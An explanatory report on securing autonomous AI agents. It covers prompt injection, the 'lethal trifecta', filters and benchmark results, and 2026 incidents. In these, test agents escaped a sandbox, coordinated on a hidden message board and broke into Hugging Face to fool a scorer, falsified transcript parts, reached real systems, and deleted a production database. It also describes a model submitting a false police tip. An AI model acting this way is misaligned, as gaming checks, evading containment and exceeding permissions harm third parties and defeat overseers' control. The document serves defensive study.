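# Security controls for autonomous AI agents, and how governments can assess a developer's plans to deploy them

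## What is an AI agent, and why do tools and network access change the security problem?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, over many steps, with little or no human input between them. Businesses use agents to write and test code, sort support tickets, patch computers and approve purchases. The developer is the company that trains the model and usually supplies the agent built on it. The deployer is the organisation that runs the agent on its own systems. A developer that uses its agents in-house is both.

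Agents are now a security concern for governments as well as the companies that run them. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, with five partner agencies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agencies noted that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and advised organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The reasons for this caution lie in how agents work.

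### The parts of an agent, and one task from start to finish

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, described the parts in January 2026 in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). An agent has at least one generative AI model, plus "scaffolding", the ordinary software around the model that equips it with tools. (Under a recent executive order US agencies now write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains, so an "SI agent" in a federal document is simply an AI agent.)

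The model on its own only turns text into more text. It cannot open a file or send an email. When it outputs a request to use a tool, known as a tool call, the surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists the common tools: web browsing, running code, files and databases, outside services such as mail, payments and cloud computing, and messages to other agents. Between calls, the software keeps a memory of the conversation so far, intermediate results and the model's working notes. Some systems save this memory for later sessions. Many tools also need a credential, meaning a password, key or token that proves identity to a system and gives access to it. Some agents can also start other agents, called sub-agents, to do part of the job.

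In Dehghantanha's example, a coding assistant has web access and a shell, the tool that runs commands on a computer. The user asks it to find trending Python projects and set one up on the local machine. The software passes the model this request and a description of the tools. The model first calls the browser, so the software fetches a page of projects and adds the text to the memory. The model then processes the request and the list, selects a project and calls the shell to download it. The software adds the project's setup notes to the memory, and the model calls the shell again to run the setup. This cycle of planning, choosing a tool, executing and updating the memory repeats until the agent reaches its goal, exhausts its budget or refuses to continue.

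Nobody approved those steps one by one. Suppose an attacker has added a line to the project's README, the file of notes that comes with most software, telling any AI that reads it to download and run a program from the attacker's site. The model receives this line in the same stream of text as the user's request, and may use the shell to obey it. This is called prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material the agent reads so that the agent acts for the attacker. Defences exist, but Dehghantanha judges them not yet reliable. The survey attributes the failure to the combination of trust in retrieved text and unchecked use of a tool. If the agent had no shell, the same line could at worst produce a bad answer.

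### How an agent differs from a program and from a chatbot

An ordinary program runs instructions that a programmer wrote, while an AI agent takes actions chosen by a model. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), a submission to NIST from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, describes how this changes the security problem. The model's behaviour comes from billions of learned parameters, and the same input can lead to different actions on different days. When an ordinary program fails, an engineer can trace the fault to particular lines of code, rewrite them and test the repair. A model has no equivalent lines to rewrite, and retraining may remove a fault from the cases somebody thought to test but leave it in others. A hijacked agent may also leave little evidence beyond slightly wrong output. The submission somewhat overstates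 the contrast by describing ordinary software as open to exhaustive testing, which no large program is, but its point about repair still holds.

A chatbot without tools is just as unpredictable, but its errors affect the world only if a reader acts on them, so the reader serves as a safeguard even if nobody planned it. With an agent, a person reviews the action only after it happens, if at all. NIST limited its inquiry to systems that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself" and excluded chatbots that do not act autonomously. This boundary is blurry in practice, and Hayum and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot that searches the web or runs code is already partway across it.

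Network access adds risk because it exposes the model to text from anyone who can publish a web page or send an email, and because it gives the model a way to send private data out. An agent that reads confidential files on a machine with no network connection is a poor target for data theft. If the same agent can also browse the web, a stranger can put instructions in a web page that get the agent to send them the files.

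Memory and sub-agents let one compromise last longer and spread further. A planted instruction that the agent saves to a file can take effect again in a later session, and one agent's output can become another's input without a person passing it on. Hayum and colleagues cite an experiment by Gu and others in which a malicious input, placed in a single agent's memory, spread through a simulated network of a million agents in 27 to 31 rounds of one-to-one exchanges. They note that real networks are less uniform, so the result does not predict how fast an attack would spread in practice.

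The danger therefore depends on the deployment at least as much as on the model. Hayum and colleagues compare a coding agent on trusted infrastructure, prompted only by trusted employees, with a customer-facing agent that has open web access and reads email and documents unchecked. The two could run on the same model, so an assessor who tested only the model would miss most of the difference between them.

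### The basic controls

Least privilege, a computer security rule much older than AI agents, limits damage by giving a user or program only the access its task needs. For the coding assistant, that might mean one project folder rather than the whole disk. Credentials put the rule into effect. A thief can do less with a key that opens one database for ten minutes than with a permanent key to everything. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete.

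A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep what runs inside it from affecting anything outside. If the coding assistant worked in one, the attacker's program would run on a machine with nothing else on it. Egress control limits which outside addresses a system may contact, usually by blocking all addresses except those on a permitted list. It could have stopped the assistant from fetching the program. Monitoring means that people or software check an agent's actions to catch what these limits let through.

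### Four sources of harm

An agent can cause harm because an outsider hijacks it, a user misuses it, it pursues a task in a harmful way, or someone sets it up incorrectly. The Five Eyes guidance gives an example of each.

An outsider can send a phishing email with hidden instructions that cause an agent monitoring the inbox to download malware. An insider can misuse a patching agent by asking it to install an update on every machine and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the request came from outside the privileged IT group. An agent can also pursue its goal in unauthorised ways. For example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they cause reboots. Researchers call this specification gaming, where the agent meets the literal goal but defeats its purpose.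 Finally, an agent can be badly configured, such as a support-ticket agent that receives broad access at start-up and keeps relying on old permission decisions instead of checking each new request.

Official documents categorise the risks differently. NIST's request for information named three novel risks: attacks that feed a model hostile data, backdoors deliberately planted in a model, and uncompromised models whose behaviour is nonetheless a threat. It expressly excluded the misuse of agents for cyberattacks. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) introduced a separate term for the agent's own conduct. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's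 limits or human oversight. The system is the source of such an incident, rather than the target as in an ordinary cyber incident. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so a prompt injection counts as an instruction, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out.

The distinction matters for defence because a control built for one source often doesn't work against another. A filter that screens incoming text for planted instructions may catch the phishing email, but it would not help with the uptime agent, which received no hostile text. A check on what each user may request would have stopped the insider, but it would miss an outsider's injection that arrives during a legitimate user's session. Training a model to respect the intent behind a goal might help with the uptime agent but would not fix a stale permission.

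Least privilege comes closest to covering every case, because it limits the damage no matter who starts it. But the access an agent needs for its job is often the same access that can cause harm. For example, an agent that keeps servers running may well need control over updates and reboots. Least privilege can also be misconfigured. Sandboxes and egress control have a similar limit, because an agent whose job is to email suppliers must be able to send email. Dehghantanha concludes that no single safeguard is reliable under worst-case inputs, and ASD's ACSC and its partners likewise call for several overlapping layers.

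Real cases also mix the sources. According to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database and its backups. The agent took this step on its own, but its setup allowed it. The company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation.

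### Five risk categories and the confused deputy

ASD's ACSC and its partners group the risks into five categories, based on where the weakness lies rather than who triggers the harm.

- Privilege risks come from access beyond what the function requires, such as a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings.
- Design and configuration risks come from choices made before the agent starts work, such as checking permissions only once or failing to separate one agent's environment from the next.
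- Behaviour risks cover specification gaming, misread intentions and deception, as well as manipulation by attackers.
- Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and outside components. In the agencies' scenario a small fault makes agents hand tasks back and forth until the system strains, and other agents then accept invented results as true.
- Accountability risks appear when several agents contribute to an outcome, such as a wrong payment, and the scattered logs do not show which of them caused it.

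The categories overlap. For example, the agencies classify the insider's firewall-log request under behaviour, although excessive permissions made it possible. The overlap does no harm when a deployer uses the categories as a checklist, but different people using them to count incidents would get different totals.

In the agencies' scenario for privilege risk, an organisation puts an agent in charge of procurement approvals and messages to vendors. To reduce friction, the organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Over time, other agents come to rely on its outputs and trust its actions. A malicious actor then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow that everybody had rated low-risk. Through that tool, the attacker gains all of the agent's permissions and uses carefully worded requests to modify contracts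 and approve payments. This triggers no alerts, and the audit logs show a trusted agent acting within its permissions, which delays discovery.

Security engineers call this pattern the "confused deputy", in which a trusted program uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. Checking the agent's identity would not have helped, because the payments did come from the agent. Narrower access would have reduced the loss. The agencies recommend a fresh check on every request, which would have given the organisation a chance to ask on whose behalf the agent was paying. The scenario is invented, and the guidance has no figures on how often similar incidents occur.

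Unlike many real organisations, the imaginary one gave its agent its own identity. The OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that users across industries share their passwords, keys and session cookies with agents. Every log then records the person, so an investigator cannot distinguish the agent's actions from its owner's. The foundation considers this the most pressing threat to agents today, ahead of any novel technical exploit. It develops digital identity standards and could be expected to rank the problem highly, but the practice would defeat any control that depends on knowing who acted.

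### Old principles, new conditions

NIST took comments on its request for information until 9 March 2026 and published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (NIST AI 800-5; Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) that May. Commenters widely agreed that agents present new security threats, that concerns about these threats are holding back adoption, and that fundamental cybersecurity principles remain relevant but need adapting. They wanted government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. These are the opinions of people who chose to respond, some with products or standards to promote, and they do not measure how well any control performs.

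Part of the problem is that deployers are not applying established security principles. M3AAWG, an industry group of internet, email, hosting and security companies, told NIST that its members see deployments that give agents far too much access with too little containment. Fixing this depends more on applying those principles consistently than on new research.

Other parts of security do need new work for agents. An administrator can list what a payroll program will touch before installing it. An agent chooses its steps as it works, so the access it needs changes during a task, and a permission list drawn up in advance will either block access it needs or allow more than is safe. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest granting rights for each sub-task and revoking them as soon as it ends. Investigation is also harder, because an agent may act differently when given the same prompt again, and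 its logs can be huge and repetitive.

Containment may need the largest change. A sandbox with a small gap can hold an ordinary program for years because nothing in the program searches for the gap. According to National Law Review, however, the October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to design controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities.

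## What went wrong when AI agents reached systems they were not meant to reach in 2026?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. This is probably the best-documented case of agents finding gaps in their containment, because OpenAI and Hugging Face have published accounts and outside researchers obtained more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own test records, where it found further cases.

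### What OpenAI was testing

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products to measure the most its models could do. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software packages through Artifactory, an in-house service that was connected to the internet.

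The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, and a research model for internal use only. The research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

### May to early July: the warnings

The behaviour first appeared in training, two months before the break-in. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent kept trying, and attempted unsuccessfully to get internet access through the package service. On 12 May another agent, also missing a file, left a note in the service asking whether any other agent had it. Others found the note and added their own, and the service became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart.

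By 26 May agents were reaching the internet through the service. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On 26 May, OpenAI agents in an unrelated training job used Hugging Face users' login tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face's site. This was more than six weeks before the July break-in at the same company, and OpenAI has found no link between the two.

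At this stage, agents that should have been separate shared one service and one credential, and the egress control around each sandbox did not cover the service next to it. Escalation also failed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the technical report, the leaders who handled the next security incident did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

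On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package service. The next day a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to the evaluation and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

The monitoring worked in this instance, since the alert came within about a day and led staff to the right activity. The failure was in deciding how to respond. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate and who can stop a run, which suggests that the on-call staff had little guidance.

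The agents carried on until the service crashed late on 4 July. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident, found signs of the administrator-level compromise, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It blocked the weaknesses it knew of, reported the flaw to the service's maker on 6 July and resumed testing on 7 July. But sandboxed agents still shared a service that could reach the internet, and early on 8 July agents were online again.

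### 8 to 13 July: the break-in

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied this phase for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them made contact through a new message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to take part in the attack.

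Most of this activity came from agents with tasks they could not solve. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got each answer. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not check how agents got their answers, so trying to fool it could not have raised their scores.

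On 9 July agents took control of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base. On 11 July they ran their first commands on Hugging Face's production servers. In under 13 hours they went from one server process to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of servers managed as a unit). *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that most of them failed. Failed attempts did little to hinder the agents, because they could quickly replace each one.

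The agents ran code on 41 production servers and took full control of at least one. They harvested credentials for Hugging Face's cloud, code and messaging systems, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. They also changed one private repository, but the change never reached a release. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or applications, and its published software was clean. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Modal said the agents got into a customer's application but did not breach its platform. In all, OpenAI counted four accounts on four outside services that its models had used.

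Egress control failed much as it had in May, and monitoring failed too. OpenAI already had software that scans a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI says, in hindsight, that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The METR and Redwood researchers did not set out to confirm this claim.

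Hugging Face's own servers had weaknesses in how they processed uploaded datasets. The worst of the attack also happened on a weekend, and the company has since changed its alert system so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of AI software that sorts its security logs. It published its disclosure on 16 July and reported the break-in to law enforcement. It could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible but did not know which model the system used. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff then switched to a model they could run on their own machines.

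On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. By then, OpenAI's agents were working in its own research network. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring tool raised an alert. At 14:43 agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for that tool. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five hours after the alert.

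The next day the responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the intrusion. The two companies had been investigating the same intruder, as OpenAI said publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI learned of the attack only after an alert about its own systems, during an investigation that had begun for another reason. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) presents the delay of about a week as a main finding. OpenAI's technical report and the METR and Redwood study both came out on 26 August.

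### Bad alignment or bad testing practice?

Alignment means that a model pursues what its developers and users intend. In *OpenAI*, a CyberScoop article on the technical report, Greg Otto wrote that the company had concluded this was a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI named four patterns of misaligned behaviour: cheating for reward, persisting at impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation, and adopting other agents' goals. It also admitted that it had not extended its product safeguards to these tests.

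There is evidence for the alignment half. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that agents' attempts to probe their environment had increased during one of the research model's training runs, and that some of those attempts earned a reward. In one case, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and received credit for the answer.

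The agents' written reasoning during the attack supports the same conclusion. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents recognised the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated over causing unauthorised harm, then continued when another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part.

Critics have put more weight on how OpenAI ran the test. Keirstead, quoted in The Stack, asked why the environment allowed any outbound connection. He said high-security tests normally use a data diode, a device that lets data pass in only one direction. OpenAI's tools raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, so he went too far in thinking that OpenAI did not monitor the environment. But staff received a warning in June and let the run continue, which is arguably worse for the company than a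 lack of monitoring.

Others objected to how people described the incident. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, wrote on LinkedIn that if he had committed felony hacking, lawyers rather than marketers would have written his press release (The National, 2026). Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute called the "rogue AI" coverage abysmal, according to ndurner's *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*.

The two explanations are partly about different questions. Alignment is relevant to why the agents tried to get out, and testing practice to why they succeeded and went on for weeks. The break-in appears to fit the US agencies' definition of a control incident, but this does not establish who or what was at fault.

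Several experiments would help, and OpenAI has run an early version of one. It repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, and the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions. If that result holds up, the company's choice of set-up made a large difference, which supports the critics. It would also mean that the models behaved acceptably only with those restraints, so it would not show that the models themselves were aligned.

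The agents' original instructions matter for the same reason, but Forlini noted that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave them. If the agents were told to stay on the test machines, they disobeyed by carrying out the attack. If they were told only to capture the answer, more of the blame would shift to the testers.

Researchers could also put models without the same training into the same environment. If those models broke out about as often, the environment would look like the main cause. The Decoder reported that METR has asked for the access such work needs: the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews and searches of the training data. METR would also like developers to test whether removing parts of the training data changes the behaviour.

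Outsiders have so far examined mostly the alignment half. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI chose which dates the study covered, could redact non-public information, and excluded its own investigation and planned repairs. The researchers had to use AI agents for much of the reading, and they described those agents as often unreliable.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, but OpenAI wrote that no attempt it observed had altered the logs its graders and monitors see. This difference is unresolved, though the two findings may concern different logs.

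Most of the evidence on OpenAI's conduct comes from OpenAI itself, and even that evidence reflects badly on the company. Staff saw forbidden internet access in May and a compromised service in June and July, but testing continued or resumed each time. If OpenAI had halted testing on 27 June until someone had separated the agents from the internet-connected service, it would probably have prevented the break-in, regardless of what the models had learned in training.

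### Anthropic's tests

On 30 July Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the incidents in six, the earliest from April, according to the passage that Willison (2026) quoted. Four of the six affected the same organisation.

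These agents did not have to break out, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left an internet connection open. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and Claude treated the real computers it found as part of the exercise. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s models gained unauthorised ‘real-world’ access during testing* (2026) reported that Claude needed only basic techniques. Anthropic had also switched off safeguards that it believes would have blocked the behaviour, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

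The partner's environment had no egress control, and no one checked that the environment matched its description. Trying to load a public web page from inside it would probably have exposed the mistake. Anthropic stopped the affected tests on 23 July and told the three organisations on 27 July, according to BTW Media.

In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a batch that its first review had missed. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This process found the same four incidents.

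The open connection does not explain everything. Anthropic was most concerned about reckless behaviour by Claude Mythos 5, one of its most powerful models, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the same model took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

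Meta has said that its models, too, hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

### Visa applications and a false police tip

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a milder group of cases, in which test models had used public websites in unintended ways. Some were practising on a dummy government form. When the dummy failed to load, or a model closed it by accident, the model sometimes went to the real website and submitted the form there. Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* reported that in one run a model was told to fill in the form without submitting it, but submitted it because it expected a confirmation page before the form was sent.

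The US State Department said it had received 20 visa applications from Anthropic's agents. All were incomplete, so it processed none of them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

News outlets disagree about the dates of the visa applications. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) places 19 in August 2025 and one in May 2026. HuffPost's Greek article, *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, places all 20 in 2026. If the earlier date is right, most of the applications went unnoticed for more than a year.

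On 18 July, while doing tasks on randomly chosen websites, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a Philadelphia police page that asked for tips about an unsolved murder. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, but the page contained no description. A spam filter caught the message before any homicide detective saw it.

Anthropic had barred the model from creating accounts and buying things but not from submitting forms. A list of forbidden actions is weak because someone has to think of each one beforehand. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. They called the delay unacceptable.

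### An ordinary deployment

In the PocketOS deletion, an agent was doing routine work on its deployer's own systems, with no security test or sandbox involved. Least privilege failed, and the backups failed as a safeguard because the agent could reach them too. Most organisations that use agents will never run anything like ExploitGym, so their own risk is closer to this case than to the Hugging Face attack.

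### How long detection and disclosure took

In the developers' cases, most of the delay came before the developer knew about the incident. OpenAI took nine days from the first command on Hugging Face's servers to connect the attack to its agents, and one more day to announce it. The false tip went unnoticed for 72 days, and the police heard about it nine days after that. Anthropic's earliest July case went undetected for around three months, but the company published within ten days of starting to look. A reporting deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident would therefore shorten only the smaller part of the delay.

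The developer's live monitoring did not catch the outside access in any case in the table. Hugging Face caught its intruder, and Anthropic found its cases by searching old records. The last column gives the number of days from the first unauthorised act to a public statement. For Hugging Face, the count starts with the first command on its production servers.

| Case | Setting | Permission given | Control that failed | Who noticed | Days until disclosure |
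|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Internal security test, product safeguards off | Sandbox tools and a package service, no direct internet access | Egress control, separation of agents, the decision to stop | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 5 (Hugging Face), 10 (OpenAI) |
| Claude at three organisations | Security test in a partner's environment, safeguards off | Internet access, by mistake | Egress control, checks on the partner's set-up | Anthropic, in old records | 91 to 120 for the earliest |
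| Claude Opus 4.6, fourth incident | Security test, safeguards off | Internet access, by mistake | Egress control, completeness of the first review | Anthropic, while gathering records for METR | More than 210 |
| Visa applications | Practice with online forms | A dummy form, with the live web in reach | No block on the real website | Anthropic, in old records | 131 to 161 for the May application; August date disputed |
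| False police tip | Tasks on random websites | Browsing and forms, but no accounts or purchases | No limit on submitting forms | Anthropic, in old records | 83 |
| PocketOS | Commercial deployment | Deletion commands without confirmation | Least privilege, protection of backups | PocketOS | Not comparable: the company lost its own data |

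## How can an agent be stopped from obeying instructions planted in what it reads?

Unlike the 2026 incidents, a prompt injection involves an attacker giving the agent orders. Developers made large measured gains against these attacks during 2026 through training and filters, but persistent attackers still succeed in some settings. Stricter designs can rule out some attacks completely, but agents built this way complete fewer tasks.

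### Orders and reading matter in one stream

A language model receives a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever a tool has just fetched. Markers separate these parts, and the model learns in training to treat them differently, but nothing in the software forces it to.

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. Websites used to paste visitors' text straight into database commands, so a visitor could type a command of their own. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never runs the text. Language models have no separate channel for instructions. Cleaning up retrieved text and marking where it begins and ends both help, but Dehghantanha still treats the model as an untrusted author of code, whose output other software must check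 before anything runs.

The attacks also take little effort to spread. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), the report it published with the model, Anthropic points out that one text planted on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it. The attacker doesn't need to know who the users are.

### An email assistant with three abilities

Suppose an assistant can read a woman's incoming mail, search her old messages and send new ones. She asks it to summarise the morning's email. One message is a sales pitch from a stranger, with a hidden line telling the assistant to find her latest bank security code and forward it to an outside address. When the assistant fetches the message, its model treats the hidden line as part of the task. The assistant searches for the code, sends it and then writes an ordinary summary.

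This theft needs untrusted text, private data and a way to send the data out. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, called the combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. The theft fails if any one of the three is missing. If the assistant reads only the woman's own notes, the stranger's line never reaches the model. If it works in a separate mailbox that holds only public enquiries, it may obey the line but has no code to find. If it cannot send anything, it may find the code and show it to her, but it cannot pass the code to the stranger.

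"Cannot send" has to cover every way data can leave. An assistant without an email tool might still display an image from a web address, and if that address contains the stolen code, whoever runs the site receives it.

Removing one ability is the most dependable defence against data theft, and a deployer can do it without waiting for new research. But people buy email assistants to do all three things, and removing one still leaves other kinds of harm possible. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a planted instruction makes an assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user misses the deadline even though no data leaves the mailbox.

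### Training the model to ignore planted instructions

To train a model to ignore planted instructions, the developer builds practice tasks in which a web page, file or email contains one. Training rewards the model for finishing the user's task and penalises it for obeying the planted instruction. Human testers or automated attackers then look for new wordings that the model still obeys, and the developer adds these to the next round of training. Some developers also teach the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's and to treat text from tools as having no authority.

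The model cannot ignore every instruction it finds, because users often want it to follow some of them. For example, someone who asks a coding agent to install a program expects it to follow the steps in the program's README. The model has to judge which instructions the user would want followed, and a clever attacker can mislead it.

Training makes a large difference. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several developers, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not significantly harder to attack, so a deployer can't assume that the most capable model is the safest. The researchers concluded that robustness depends more on the model family and its training than on capability.

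Telling the model what to ignore takes much less work. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) tested this on 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download. It used a version of AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024. AgentDojo gives an agent 97 everyday tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. Its current version has 949 test cases, each combining a task with a planted instruction. The benchmark measures how many tasks the agent completes and how many planted instructions it carries out.

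Reflection AI tested models against a single fixed attack, a message that poses as the user and asks for something else to be done first. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 43.4% of cases against Inkling 1T, 32.5% against GPT-OSS-120B and 3.1% against Reflection's own Beam. It never succeeded against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Kimi K3. The company then added a short policy to the models' standing instructions, stating that text from tools is data and that only the user's request shows what the user wants. The attack's success rate fell to 1.1% against Inkling, 5.2% against GPT-OSS-120B and 0.3% against Beam. No model's task completion rate on this benchmark fell by more than about five percentage points.

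This is a very good result for a few sentences of text, but the attacker in this test never tried a second wording. Defences that developers tested only against fixed attacks have done much worse against attackers who adapt.

Reflection AI also commissioned Gray Swan, a security company, to attack the Beam model with an automated tool that could make up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Few of the tool's planted instructions worked, but at least one succeeded in most of the scenarios. Gray Swan ran Beam in different agent software, so the test doesn't show how well the added policy would have resisted these attacks.

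### Filters on what comes in and what goes out

An input filter checks each tool result before the model acts on it and flags text that looks like a planted instruction. An output filter checks each tool call the model proposes and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic uses input filters, which it calls probes, across many of its products, and adds an output filter in some. In the email example, the input filter might catch the hidden line. If it failed and the model obeyed, the output filter might block the tool call that would send a security code to an unknown address.

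Safeguards help much more in some settings than in others. With Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser, they cut the attack success rate from 31.5% of attempts to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. They helped much less when the earlier Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface. VentureBeat reported that an attacker with 200 attempts broke through 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, so a good result for one use of a model is weak evidence about another.

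Most filters are AI models, and an attacker may be able to word an instruction that gets past them. Filters also block some harmless work.

A filter can also fail because it checks which tool an agent uses but not where the details in the request came from. In *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, Sidik and Rokach (2026) describe a system that gives an agent only the tools its type of task needs and checks every call. In their own tests, it blocked every attempt to run shell commands. On the AgentDojo benchmark, however, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded only from 90.3% to 88.9%, because the planted instructions misused tools the task required. A filter that looks at which tool the agent is using can't easily distinguish an email to an attacker from an email to a colleague. The paper is a preprint and the AgentDojo test used one model, but the explanation probably applies to any defence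 that ignores where an address or account number came from.

Sidik and Rokach used the same type of attack and the same number of test cases as Reflection AI, yet their undefended agent failed 90% of the time, while two of Reflection AI's undefended agents never failed. An AgentDojo score therefore describes a particular model running in particular software, and a developer who quotes one should name both.

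### How often attacks succeed

The broadest recent comparison of models is in Anthropic's system card for Opus 5. It uses a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several developers. Anthropic selected 1,130 attacks that had worked well across different models and tried them in 28 scenarios. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and its model came first, so an independent repeat would be useful. It tested Claude models without extra safeguards but tested competitors' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards.

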